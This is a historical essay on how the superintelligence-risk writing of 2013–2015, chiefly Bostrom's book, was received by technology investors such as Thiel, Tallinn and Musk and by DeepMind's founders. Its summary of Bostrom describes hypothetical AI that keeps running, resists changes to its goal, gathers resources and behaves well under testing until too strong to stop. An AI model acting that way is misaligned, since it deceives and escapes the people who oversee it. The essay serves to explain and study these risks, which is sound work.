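# How technology executives received the superintelligence-risk writing of 2014 and 2015

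## What the books and essays of 2013 to 2015 argued

Between 2013 and 2015 a small group of authors warned the general public that people could build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could end humanity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest version of this warning in his book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which defined its terms carefully. Three technology leaders publicly recommended the book: Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft; and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In December 2015 Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build very capable AI. People still disagree about whether the warnings helped cause the investment that followed.

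Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does only one task. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Neither AGI nor superintelligence existed in 2014, and Bostrom stressed that essentially every AI system then in use was narrow.

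The central idea was about fifty years old. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that was better than people at all such tasks would therefore design better machines, which would design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine let people keep it under control.

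### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom starts with five routes to superintelligence: writing AI software, copying a human brain into a computer in fine detail, improving biological brains (such as by selecting embryos), connecting brains to computers, and organising people and networks better. He expects machines to reach the highest intelligence in the end. Brundage (2015) summarised the reasons in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of Bostrom's book: engineers can copy a digital mind, edit it, and give it more memory and processors.

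The next question is how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take. Bostrom's model is a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Bostrom treats a system's rate of improvement as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. The effort comes from the project's own staff, from other researchers around the world and, once the system is good enough at AI research, from the system itself. He uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

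Bostrom's worked example begins with a system that outsiders improve at a steady effort *c*. The system gets easier to improve as its intelligence, *I*, increases, so its recalcitrance is 1/*I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and he sets *c* so that intelligence doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. When the system adds its own effort, equal to its intelligence, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Bostrom reports the first doubling and the thousandfold gain under self-improvement; the other entries below follow from the same two equations.

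| Ability relative to the crossover | Months needed, outside effort only | Months needed, system also improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 36 | 12.2 |
| 8 times | 54 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 times | 179 | just under 18 |

At 18 months the solution goes to infinity, which no physical machine can do, and Bostrom says the assumption about recalcitrance would fail before then. His numbers are illustrative. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, the same feedback gives ordinary exponential growth, whose speed depends on a constant nobody has measured. He concludes that a takeoff lasting from minutes to a few years looks more likely than one lasting decades, though he does not rule out the slower one. Others call the extreme case a hard takeoff, which would be over in days or weeks, before people could respond.

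This step drew the most informed criticism. Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, that the ratio is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on how its two parts behave. Grace applied the idea to Google. If the company made its search engine 10% faster, and staff spent about 0.5% of their hours searching, it would save 0.05% of its working time, a very weak feedback loop. Grace also found surprisingly little relation between public funding for renewable energy and measures of technical progress. Brundage collected two further objections. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a name for many separate skills, with no single place where one project could improve them all. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might impose a limit on machines just as it does on people.

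If the takeoff is fast, the leading project may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leader was one to 60 months ahead of the nearest follower. A takeoff lasting weeks would usually end before a rival's had begun. Even a one-year takeoff could leave a single winner. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, takes nine months to reach the crossover and needs only three more to reach superintelligence. It finishes at month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

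Such a system's behaviour would depend on its goal, and Bostrom sees no reason to expect a wise one. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and more or less any level of that skill could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A system could devote enormous ability to calculating the digits of pi or maximising the number of paperclips. Such goals are also much easier to program than human flourishing, so a team in a hurry is more likely to install one.

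Bostrom argues that a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous, because most goals favour the same intermediate steps. A system is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, if nobody alters the goal, if its abilities grow, and if it controls more matter and energy. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Such a system could harm human beings without malice, since they might be a threat to it and "they certainly constitute physical resources". Combining these points with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome.

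The control problem is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Builders can limit what a system can do, by confining it or fitting tripwires that shut it down, or they can try to shape its goals. Bostrom finds gaps in the obvious versions of both approaches. A system told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into a grin. Testing in a sealed environment fails too, because a system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop. Brundage thought the book explained well why such simple approaches would not work, but noted that none of the better solutions was ready to build.

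Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build AGI, granted that the case for superintelligence risk had some logical foundation. But in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review essay named after Bostrom's book, he objected that arguments showing only that disaster is possible often come across as showing that it is likely.

### Dates and races

Bostrom says in his preface that his argument does not depend on an imminent breakthrough or on anyone being able to predict when one will come. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive this century. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the later critic James Fodor took the book's timescale to be decades to centuries.

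The book does print dates, however, and they come from a survey that Bostrom ran with Vincent Müller, another philosopher. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they did it. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people to fill in an online form, and 170 did. The form asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science went on without major disruption. These were the median answers:

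| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

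The combined figures are probably biased toward early dates. Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the largest group was people who think the field should pursue AGI directly. Müller and Bostrom also excluded answers of "never" from the averages, including 28 to the 90% question. Respondents gave an average probability of 18% that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 24% that it would be "extremely good".

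Bostrom himself thought the medians put too little weight on late dates. He considered a 10% chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even 2100, too low. But he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than the respondents did; their median answer gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Readers of *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of the book, might have missed his doubts about when human-level AI would arrive, because the review said most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the century was over, if current trends continued.

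Bostrom described a model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence and each decides how much to spend on safety, knowing that this spending slows it down. If the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and the equilibrium is for every team to spend nothing on safety. In this model, the danger grows with the number of teams and as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' abilities. It shrinks when the losers still get something. Bostrom therefore wanted projects to collaborate and to commit early to sharing the gains. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage agreed with the aim but thought Bostrom's book offered little on how companies in a competitive market would come to act on it.

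### The other texts and their readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is dense, and he admits in the preface that he did not quite manage to make it easy to read. It was published on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry *Superintelligence (book)*, and became a Times best-seller that year, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Khatchadourian found that Silicon Valley's leaders regarded Bostrom as a sage, while many prominent AI researchers thought his views implausible or a distraction. Goertzel traced nearly all the book's main ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had been publishing them online for about fifteen years, and credited Bostrom with putting them in a form that sober outsiders would take seriously.

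James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in 2013, before Bostrom's book. Barrat's title echoes Good's remark. His book is a journalist's account for general readers, easier to read than Bostrom's but less rigorous.

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short article. Müller and Bostrom quote its best-known lines: "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history", and it might also be the last, unless people learn to avoid the risks. The article showed readers that famous scientists shared this worry and also saw great value in success.

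The most informal of these texts may have spread most widely online. In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why, explaining superintelligence to people who had never thought about it. Readers had shared the first part about 22,000 times on social media by the day the second came out. One anonymous reader commented that superintelligent AI had seemed unlikely before the essay and quite likely after it.

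### One argument, two conclusions

Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's steps can still come away with either of two plans.

Bostrom favours developing superintelligence slowly, at least until someone knows how to control it. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so that an owl can help them build nests. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame owls first, and Bostrom dedicates the book to that sparrow. He argues that researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, so each extra decade would allow a good deal of progress on it, and that the world might also get better at cooperating. He proposes that societies hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

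The other plan is to build superintelligence first. It starts from the same decisive strategic advantage, because if one project may shape the whole future, it matters enormously which project that is. An ambitious reader can find support for this plan in several other passages. Bostrom says that a small team might make the final breakthrough, that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard, and that private individuals can do most to reduce the risk while the major players remain oblivious. He allows that a small project run by an altruist could share the benefits fairly. He also says that a superintelligence that went well would remove most other existential risks and could keep people now alive healthy indefinitely. He concedes that anyone who cares mainly about people now living has reason to hurry.

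A reader who concludes from this that "we should build it" has to add his own beliefs that somebody will build it regardless, that his team could win, and that his team would be more careful than the others. Bostrom anticipated the first belief. He mocks the researcher who reasons that a device will soon destroy the world, but "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" He replies that even if a technology is bound to arrive, it still matters when, in what context and by whose hand. He meant this as a defence of steering technology, but a founder who is confident of his own good intentions can read "by whose hand" as a reason to build the technology himself.

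The disagreement is then about whether a careful newcomer does more good because it might win than harm by adding a competitor. In Bostrom's race model, an extra team raises the risk. But the model assumes that all teams care equally about safety, so a founder who thinks his team cares more will not think the result applies to it.

### From reading to spending

For any of this writing to have moved a company's money, three things have to be true of some particular person:

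- The person read the text.
- The reading changed what the person believed about how near advanced AI was, or how valuable it would be.
- The changed belief altered what the person spent, or what the person's company put first.

An endorsement, meaning a public statement that recommends a text by name, is fair evidence that an executive read it. By 2015 newspapers had covered similar worries so widely that an executive could voice them in a speech without having read the text.

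A change of belief is harder to establish because it requires a record of what the person thought beforehand. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Musk for discussions that helped clarify his thinking, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All four talked with Bostrom before he finished the book, so any influence his ideas had on them may predate it. Becoming more afraid of AI is also different from coming to believe that it is near or valuable, though a reader can do both.

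Companies could also have invested in AI because the programs were visibly improving in these years, whether or not anyone there had read Bostrom. An executive who was hiring AI researchers in 2013 and still hiring them in 2015 counts as a case of influence only if the reading changed how many the executive hired, how soon or for what purpose.

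## What technology investors already believed before the book appeared

Bostrom's book went on sale on 3 July 2014. By then Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk had all invested in DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI, and Google had bought it. The finished book can't have shaped what these men believed when they invested. Their beliefs could still have come from earlier writing on the same danger, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, or from Bostrom himself, who had been publishing and lecturing on superintelligence for more than a decade.

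### Thiel, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, invested early in Facebook and helped set up the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He met Yudkowsky in 2005, according to *The Optimist*, Hagey's (2025) biography of Sam Altman. Yudkowsky ran the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had started it in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, then decided that superintelligence would be dangerous by default and turned to how to make it safe. Thiel funded the institute but later soured on the movement around it.

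Thiel also helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of recorded talks, includes a 2009 panel called "Changing the world" with Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing. Yudkowsky also gave a talk that year on cognitive biases and giant risks. The list shows that Thiel was appearing in public with Yudkowsky five years before Bostrom's book, whereas the account of their 2005 meeting depends on what people told Hagey about twenty years later.

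Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also came to the subject through Yudkowsky, whose talk in 2000 made him take superintelligence seriously, according to Hagey. Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, and on Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, concentrated on the last of the 43 slides. There Legg listed three assumptions about the early 2020s and drew two conclusions from them, and he called the result "the Halloween Scenario".

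Legg was picturing frightening machines within about fifteen years, much sooner than the median forecast in Müller and Bostrom's later survey. Few researchers at the time would discuss AGI at all. By 2011 he had helped found a company to build AI, and that year he told an interviewer that AI was his "number one risk for this century". At various times he put the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 50%.

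### DeepMind's first money

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London in 2009. The next year, they and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, went looking for money. Few investors cared about artificial intelligence then, because fifty years of research had produced nothing close to a human brain, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people.

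Legg took Hassabis to the 2010 Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis told the Times that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, he had what he remembers as about a minute of Thiel's attention, and he used it to explain that chess is so good because of the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors.

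According to both the Times article and Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Yudkowsky made the introduction. The biography's version is taken here from *Book Review*, a Substack essay about it. The two accounts are not fully independent, because both writers interviewed Hassabis. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works, says he spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Much of what follows about DeepMind's early dealings therefore comes from Hassabis's memory, and he had reason to remember his choices as principled.

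It is harder to say what Thiel believed when he invested in DeepMind. He had supported Yudkowsky's institute for years, so he knew the case that AGI was possible and dangerous. But Mallaby explains the decision mostly by Thiel's investment style. According to a second *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people would have invested in it. By late 2012 he no longer wanted to invest more, because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who thought the first AGI project would decide humanity's future would have had strong reason to continue. Thiel seems to have learned from Yudkowsky's circle to take AGI seriously as an investment, but perhaps without much of their urgency.

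The introduction probably mattered more than anything Thiel believed. In 2010 very few people with money would listen to a pitch for AGI, and Yudkowsky's conference had given the founders access to one of them. They might have found someone else, but it would have been much harder then than three years later.

The founders had already decided whether to hold back or build first, a question Bostrom's book would later raise. Metz and colleagues write that the three men believed their understanding of AI's risks made them the right people to protect the world from those risks. Suleyman told the Times that he saw no contradiction: "The goal is not to eliminate them or pause their development." Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, according to Mallaby, but he shared its assumption that a single leading project gave the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working together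 in seclusion, much as they had in the Manhattan Project. This is close to Bostrom's argument that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but people were already acting on the idea without his book.

### Jaan Tallinn's two kinds of spending

Of the early investors, Jaan Tallinn has the clearest record of being persuaded by something he read. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, came across Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The idea of recursive self-improvement, the step behind Good's intelligence explosion, convinced him. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he was sceptical until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a restaurant at San Francisco's airport in March 2009.

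Tallinn then paid for work on the danger. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, another risk organisation, in 2014. One of his co-founders at Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, wrote in the New York Times that he had heard the arguments many times but began to take them seriously only when he met someone known for practical work in software who believed them. Endorsements from successful engineers, such as Musk's and Gates's later recommendations of Bostrom, may persuade people whom the argument alone had not.

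Tallinn also invested in the companies that worried him, and DeepMind was among the earliest. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting the claim, which appears in some accounts, that he was one of DeepMind's original backers. The stake would have been worth roughly $6.5 million at the price Google eventually paid. He also sat on DeepMind's board, which probably gave him more influence than the shares did.

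He told Semafor that he invested because "I want to displace money that doesn't care". This works if a company would raise the same amount anyway, because a worried investor then replaces an indifferent one and gets a hearing from the founders without changing the pace of research. If the company is short of money, the worried investor helps it go faster.

Mallaby reports that DeepMind wanted $65 million in its third round and that Founders Fund, which was supposed to lead the round, withdrew from that role. DeepMind raised a little over $25 million, including $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and $9.2 million from Founders Fund. Because the round fell so far short, Tallinn's fund was not displacing less careful investors, and whatever it contributed probably added to DeepMind's budget. The amount was small, but his case meets all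 three conditions for influence. He read the argument, came to believe it, and spent money on AI that he would otherwise have had little reason to spend. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him five years before Bostrom's book appeared.

### Musk's lunch with Hassabis

Musk and Hassabis met about two years after DeepMind's first funding, at a conference organised by Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. The firm had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis arranged a tour of the SpaceX factory, and the two men had lunch in the canteen.

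Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had never considered this danger and was speechless. In *The Control Key* (2023), an extract in Time from his biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute. Musk then decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

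The silence may have been exaggerated in later accounts, since only the two men can say how the conversation went and the story flatters them both. But Musk did invest in DeepMind, breaking what the Times reports was his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

Elon Musk publicly explained why he invested in AI companies before Bostrom's book came out. On 17 June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind, and more recently in Vicarious, another start-up working on human-like AI. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014), in Entrepreneur, quotes him as saying that he was not looking for a return: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017), in Fortune, also ties the DeepMind stake to his worry about AI.

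The interview also shows roughly how far Musk's thinking had developed. He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. He said that nobody in the films had expected that result either, and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. When Kelly Evans of CNBC asked what he could do about the danger, he said he did not know. When she suggested escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly. Hassabis had made the same remark in the canteen about two years earlier, which makes it more believable that Musk's worry began at that lunch.

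Bostrom may have played a part too, through discussions with Musk while he was writing the book. If Musk really had given the danger no thought until he met Hassabis, those discussions came later. They could have shaped what Musk said on CNBC, and possibly his decision on Vicarious, but they were not the source of his worry or the $5 million.

A small investment may not have been a good way to keep watch on DeepMind. A shareholder with a few per cent may learn things that outsiders do not, but he cannot stop the research, and his money helps pay for it. Musk's attempt to keep watch may even have helped the company end up with an owner he did not want. By Isaacson's account, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, the head of Google, a few weeks after the lunch.

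### Google buys DeepMind

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Hinton then invited companies to bid to hire the three of them. Microsoft, Google, the Chinese internet company Baidu and DeepMind all bid, though DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while offers were still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

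Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the safest course. The auction changed his mind, Metz and colleagues report, because a start-up could not compete for researchers at those prices. Mallaby adds that Hassabis was tired of raising money. DeepMind had by then built a program that taught itself to play old Atari games using only the screen's pixels and the score. Page saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company.

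Musk tried to prevent the sale. In Mallaby's account, he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry" and worked with Luke Nosek of Founders Fund on a rival bid, which never reached DeepMind's board as a formal offer. If Hassabis remembers this correctly, Musk had concluded by the start of 2014 that it mattered a great deal who built AGI, and he was trying to act on that idea months before it appeared in Bostrom's book.

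Musk's quarrel with Page is weaker evidence, because the sources disagree about when it happened. Page expected digital minds to compete with human ones and thought that the best should win. When Musk objected, Page accused him of favouring his own species. Metz and colleagues place the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, a year after the book, while Mallaby places it at a party in the autumn of 2013. The quarrel is evidence of what Musk thought before he could have read the book only if Mallaby's date is right.

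Google announced its $650 million purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Facebook had offered the founders more money personally. The Times reports that Facebook would not accept their two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee its AGI work. Mallaby gives other reasons for choosing Google. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and found him just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. Google could also promise enough computing power. All of these reasons may have mattered, though the founders naturally emphasize their principles in their own account.

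The founders' worries about superintelligence led directly to the promised ethics board, a rare case of such fears changing the terms of a large business deal. The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. Musk attended the meeting, which was held at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, the board never met again.

Google priced DeepMind as a company prices scarce engineers, and fear of AI does not explain the amount. Its negotiator started at about $10 million for each of the thirty to forty most important researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total, and the founders bargained upward from there. Google had paid nearly $15 million each for Hinton and his students. It added nothing for a chance of controlling the future. Page did think that AI would be enormously important, but he had heard the case for danger from Musk and thought it wrong.

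People who had taken up the argument about superintelligence helped DeepMind get started and survive when hardly anyone else would. Once its programs worked, Google, which did not share their fear, bought the company for about ninety times Thiel's first investment and Musk's $5 million combined.

### What was left for the book to change

Bostrom's book reached a part of Silicon Valley that already knew its main claims. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom credits him with adding philosophical rigour to ideas already in circulation. Tallinn had accepted the argument in 2009, so the book had little left to persuade him of. Altman had written about AI on his blog in February 2014, five months before the book appeared.

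Musk had worked out less of the argument. In June 2014 he was worried about AI and had made two investments in it, but he didn't know what to do. In August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Barrat's book came out in 2013, so Musk could have read it before the CNBC interview, though not before he invested in DeepMind.

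None of this settles whether the book influenced executives outside the circle. Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and the founders of DeepMind knew one another, went to the same conferences and heard the argument from the same few people. Bill Gates does not appear in these accounts, and a printed book by an Oxford philosopher could reach him, or the head of a large company, without an introduction from Yudkowsky. Musk had already spent $5 million to watch DeepMind and then tried to buy it, so evidence that the book influenced him would have to be something he did after the summer of 2014 that he would not have done anyway.

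## Elon Musk's endorsement and the first large gift to safety research

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014. In January 2015 he promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. He is the clearest example from these years of someone who praised the risk writing and then funded safety work, so a direct effect of the book should be easiest to find in his case.

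### The posts of August 2014

Musk wrote, "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom," and added that people needed to be very careful with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second post that day, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was becoming more probable that they were. Pasick reproduced both posts in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* and noted that Musk had also endorsed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. A boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and loads the main program. Its work is then done, as Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

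Musk had probably read the book by then. According to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), he posted after reading it, although it did not come out in the United States until 1 September. He must have had an early or imported copy, which would not be surprising, since Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgements. Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, later used the post to promote the book but left out its comparison to nuclear weapons.

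The comparison with nuclear weapons is close to Bostrom's own view, since he argues that superintelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology. The boot loader remark is gloomier than Bostrom, who calls catastrophe a plausible default outcome but spends much of his book on how to avoid it. Musk also said the odds were getting worse, which suggests he was thinking about recent events as well as Bostrom's argument.

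### What Musk said that autumn

When CNBC asked Musk about the danger in June, he talked about the *Terminator* films, but by October he was using technical terms. He told the writer Walter Isaacson at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco that things would go very badly if a machine was capable of "recursive self-improvement" and had a harmful "utility function", meaning the quantity it tries to maximize. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports his example, in which a self-improving program assigned to get rid of spam might decide that the best way was to get rid of people.

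This is a short version of Bostrom's argument, with an intelligence explosion and a harmless-sounding goal that leads to disaster. The example may have come from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had told an interviewer that a superintelligent program for filtering viruses out of email might kill everybody, because then nobody would send any. Pasick quoted this in his article about Musk's August posts, so Musk could have read it there or in the original interview, or heard it in conversation. He may also have known the technical terms in June and chosen not to use them on television. Still, his public explanation relied on a film plot in June and described a mechanism by October, and between those months he read a book that explains the mechanism at length.

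On 24 October he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where someone in the audience asked what he thought of AI and whether he planned to enter the field. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat". He compared its makers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons, which he said "doesn't work out". He didn't say whether he planned to enter the field.

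The word "existential", in this sense, comes from Bostrom, whom Khatchadourian credits with introducing the idea of existential risk in 2002. Musk's demon is a more vivid version of the control problem. But Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation, a more conventional remedy than the collaboration between projects and early promises to share the gains that Bostrom stressed.

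### The five-year warning

In November, Musk commented on a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text of the comment. Musk wrote that progress in AGI was incredibly fast, at "a pace close to exponential", and that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. He said he was normally very much in favour of technology and had "never raised this issue until recent months". He thought the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet, which he wrote "remains to be seen".

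Other copies of Musk's comment have "artificial intelligence" where SlashGear has "artificial general intelligence", but they include his aside that he did not mean narrow AI. The comment soon disappeared from Edge. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one reader guessed that a crank had submitted it under Musk's name. Bednar reports that Musk's representatives then confirmed he had written it. He had emailed it to John Brockman, the founder of Edge, and had not meant it for publication. Its removal was therefore not a retraction, and because the email was private, it is, if anything, better evidence of what he believed than an answer given on a stage.

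Musk's dates, 2019 at five years and 2024 at ten, did not come from Bostrom's book. The median respondent in the survey Bostrom printed there gave human-level machines an even chance only by 2040, and Bostrom himself put more weight on later dates. He wrote of the intelligence explosion that "We have little idea when the detonation will occur". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

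Musk probably had AGI in mind when he wrote of "something seriously dangerous", since he had ruled out narrow AI and went on to write about superintelligences escaping. But as the person who started the LessWrong discussion pointed out, the phrase could also cover an accident far short of superintelligence.

To explain his certainty, Musk wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast the field was moving. He cited no book. One LessWrong reader suspected that he had been talking to Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also expected AGI much sooner than most people did. In 2009, Legg had described a scenario in which frightening machines appeared in the early 2020s, within Musk's ten-year limit.

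How much Musk had seen is uncertain. His stake in DeepMind ended when Google bought the company in January 2014, so his inside knowledge was about ten months old unless people there had kept him informed. Another LessWrong reader, with a technical background in AI, thought the remaining obstacles were far too large to overcome in five or ten years. This reader added that sitting in on demonstrations and talking to chief executives did not make Musk an expert.

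The book could still have changed what those demonstrations meant to him. A program that teaches itself Atari games is more alarming to someone who expects an intelligence explosion than to someone who doesn't, because a clever system may soon become an uncontrollable one. Bostrom may thus have made Musk's timescale feel more urgent without supplying it. By Musk's own account, though, his belief that advanced AI was near came from exposure to a company, which bears on the wider claim that the risk writing convinced executives that AGI was close.

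### The meeting in Puerto Rico

On the first weekend of January 2015, 79 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute ran the meeting, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found the risk organisation the year before, paid for it. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. The organisers admitted no journalists, and the participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Musk said there.

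Eleven days before he announced his gift, Musk shared a conference session with most of the people who had brought the argument about superintelligence risk to Silicon Valley. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session on the Sunday afternoon called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn were three of its four speakers, and Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel afterwards.

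The fourth speaker, Bart Selman of Cornell University, had helped run an earlier meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers considered the same idea and mostly doubted it. He told Khatchadourian that the attitude then was "it's not going to happen". Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, feared that the Puerto Rico meeting would be hostile too, and someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks. But Tegmark said that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

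Khatchadourian attributes the change mostly to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data. It had produced sudden advances in recognising speech and images, and Stuart Russell said that nearly everyone he talked to could point to progress they had not expected. Most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to the news agency Pressenza. Richard Sutton, one of the speakers, gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. Bostrom's book had also come out between the two meetings, but many prominent researchers thought his views implausible, so it is more likely that they reconsidered because of their own field's results.

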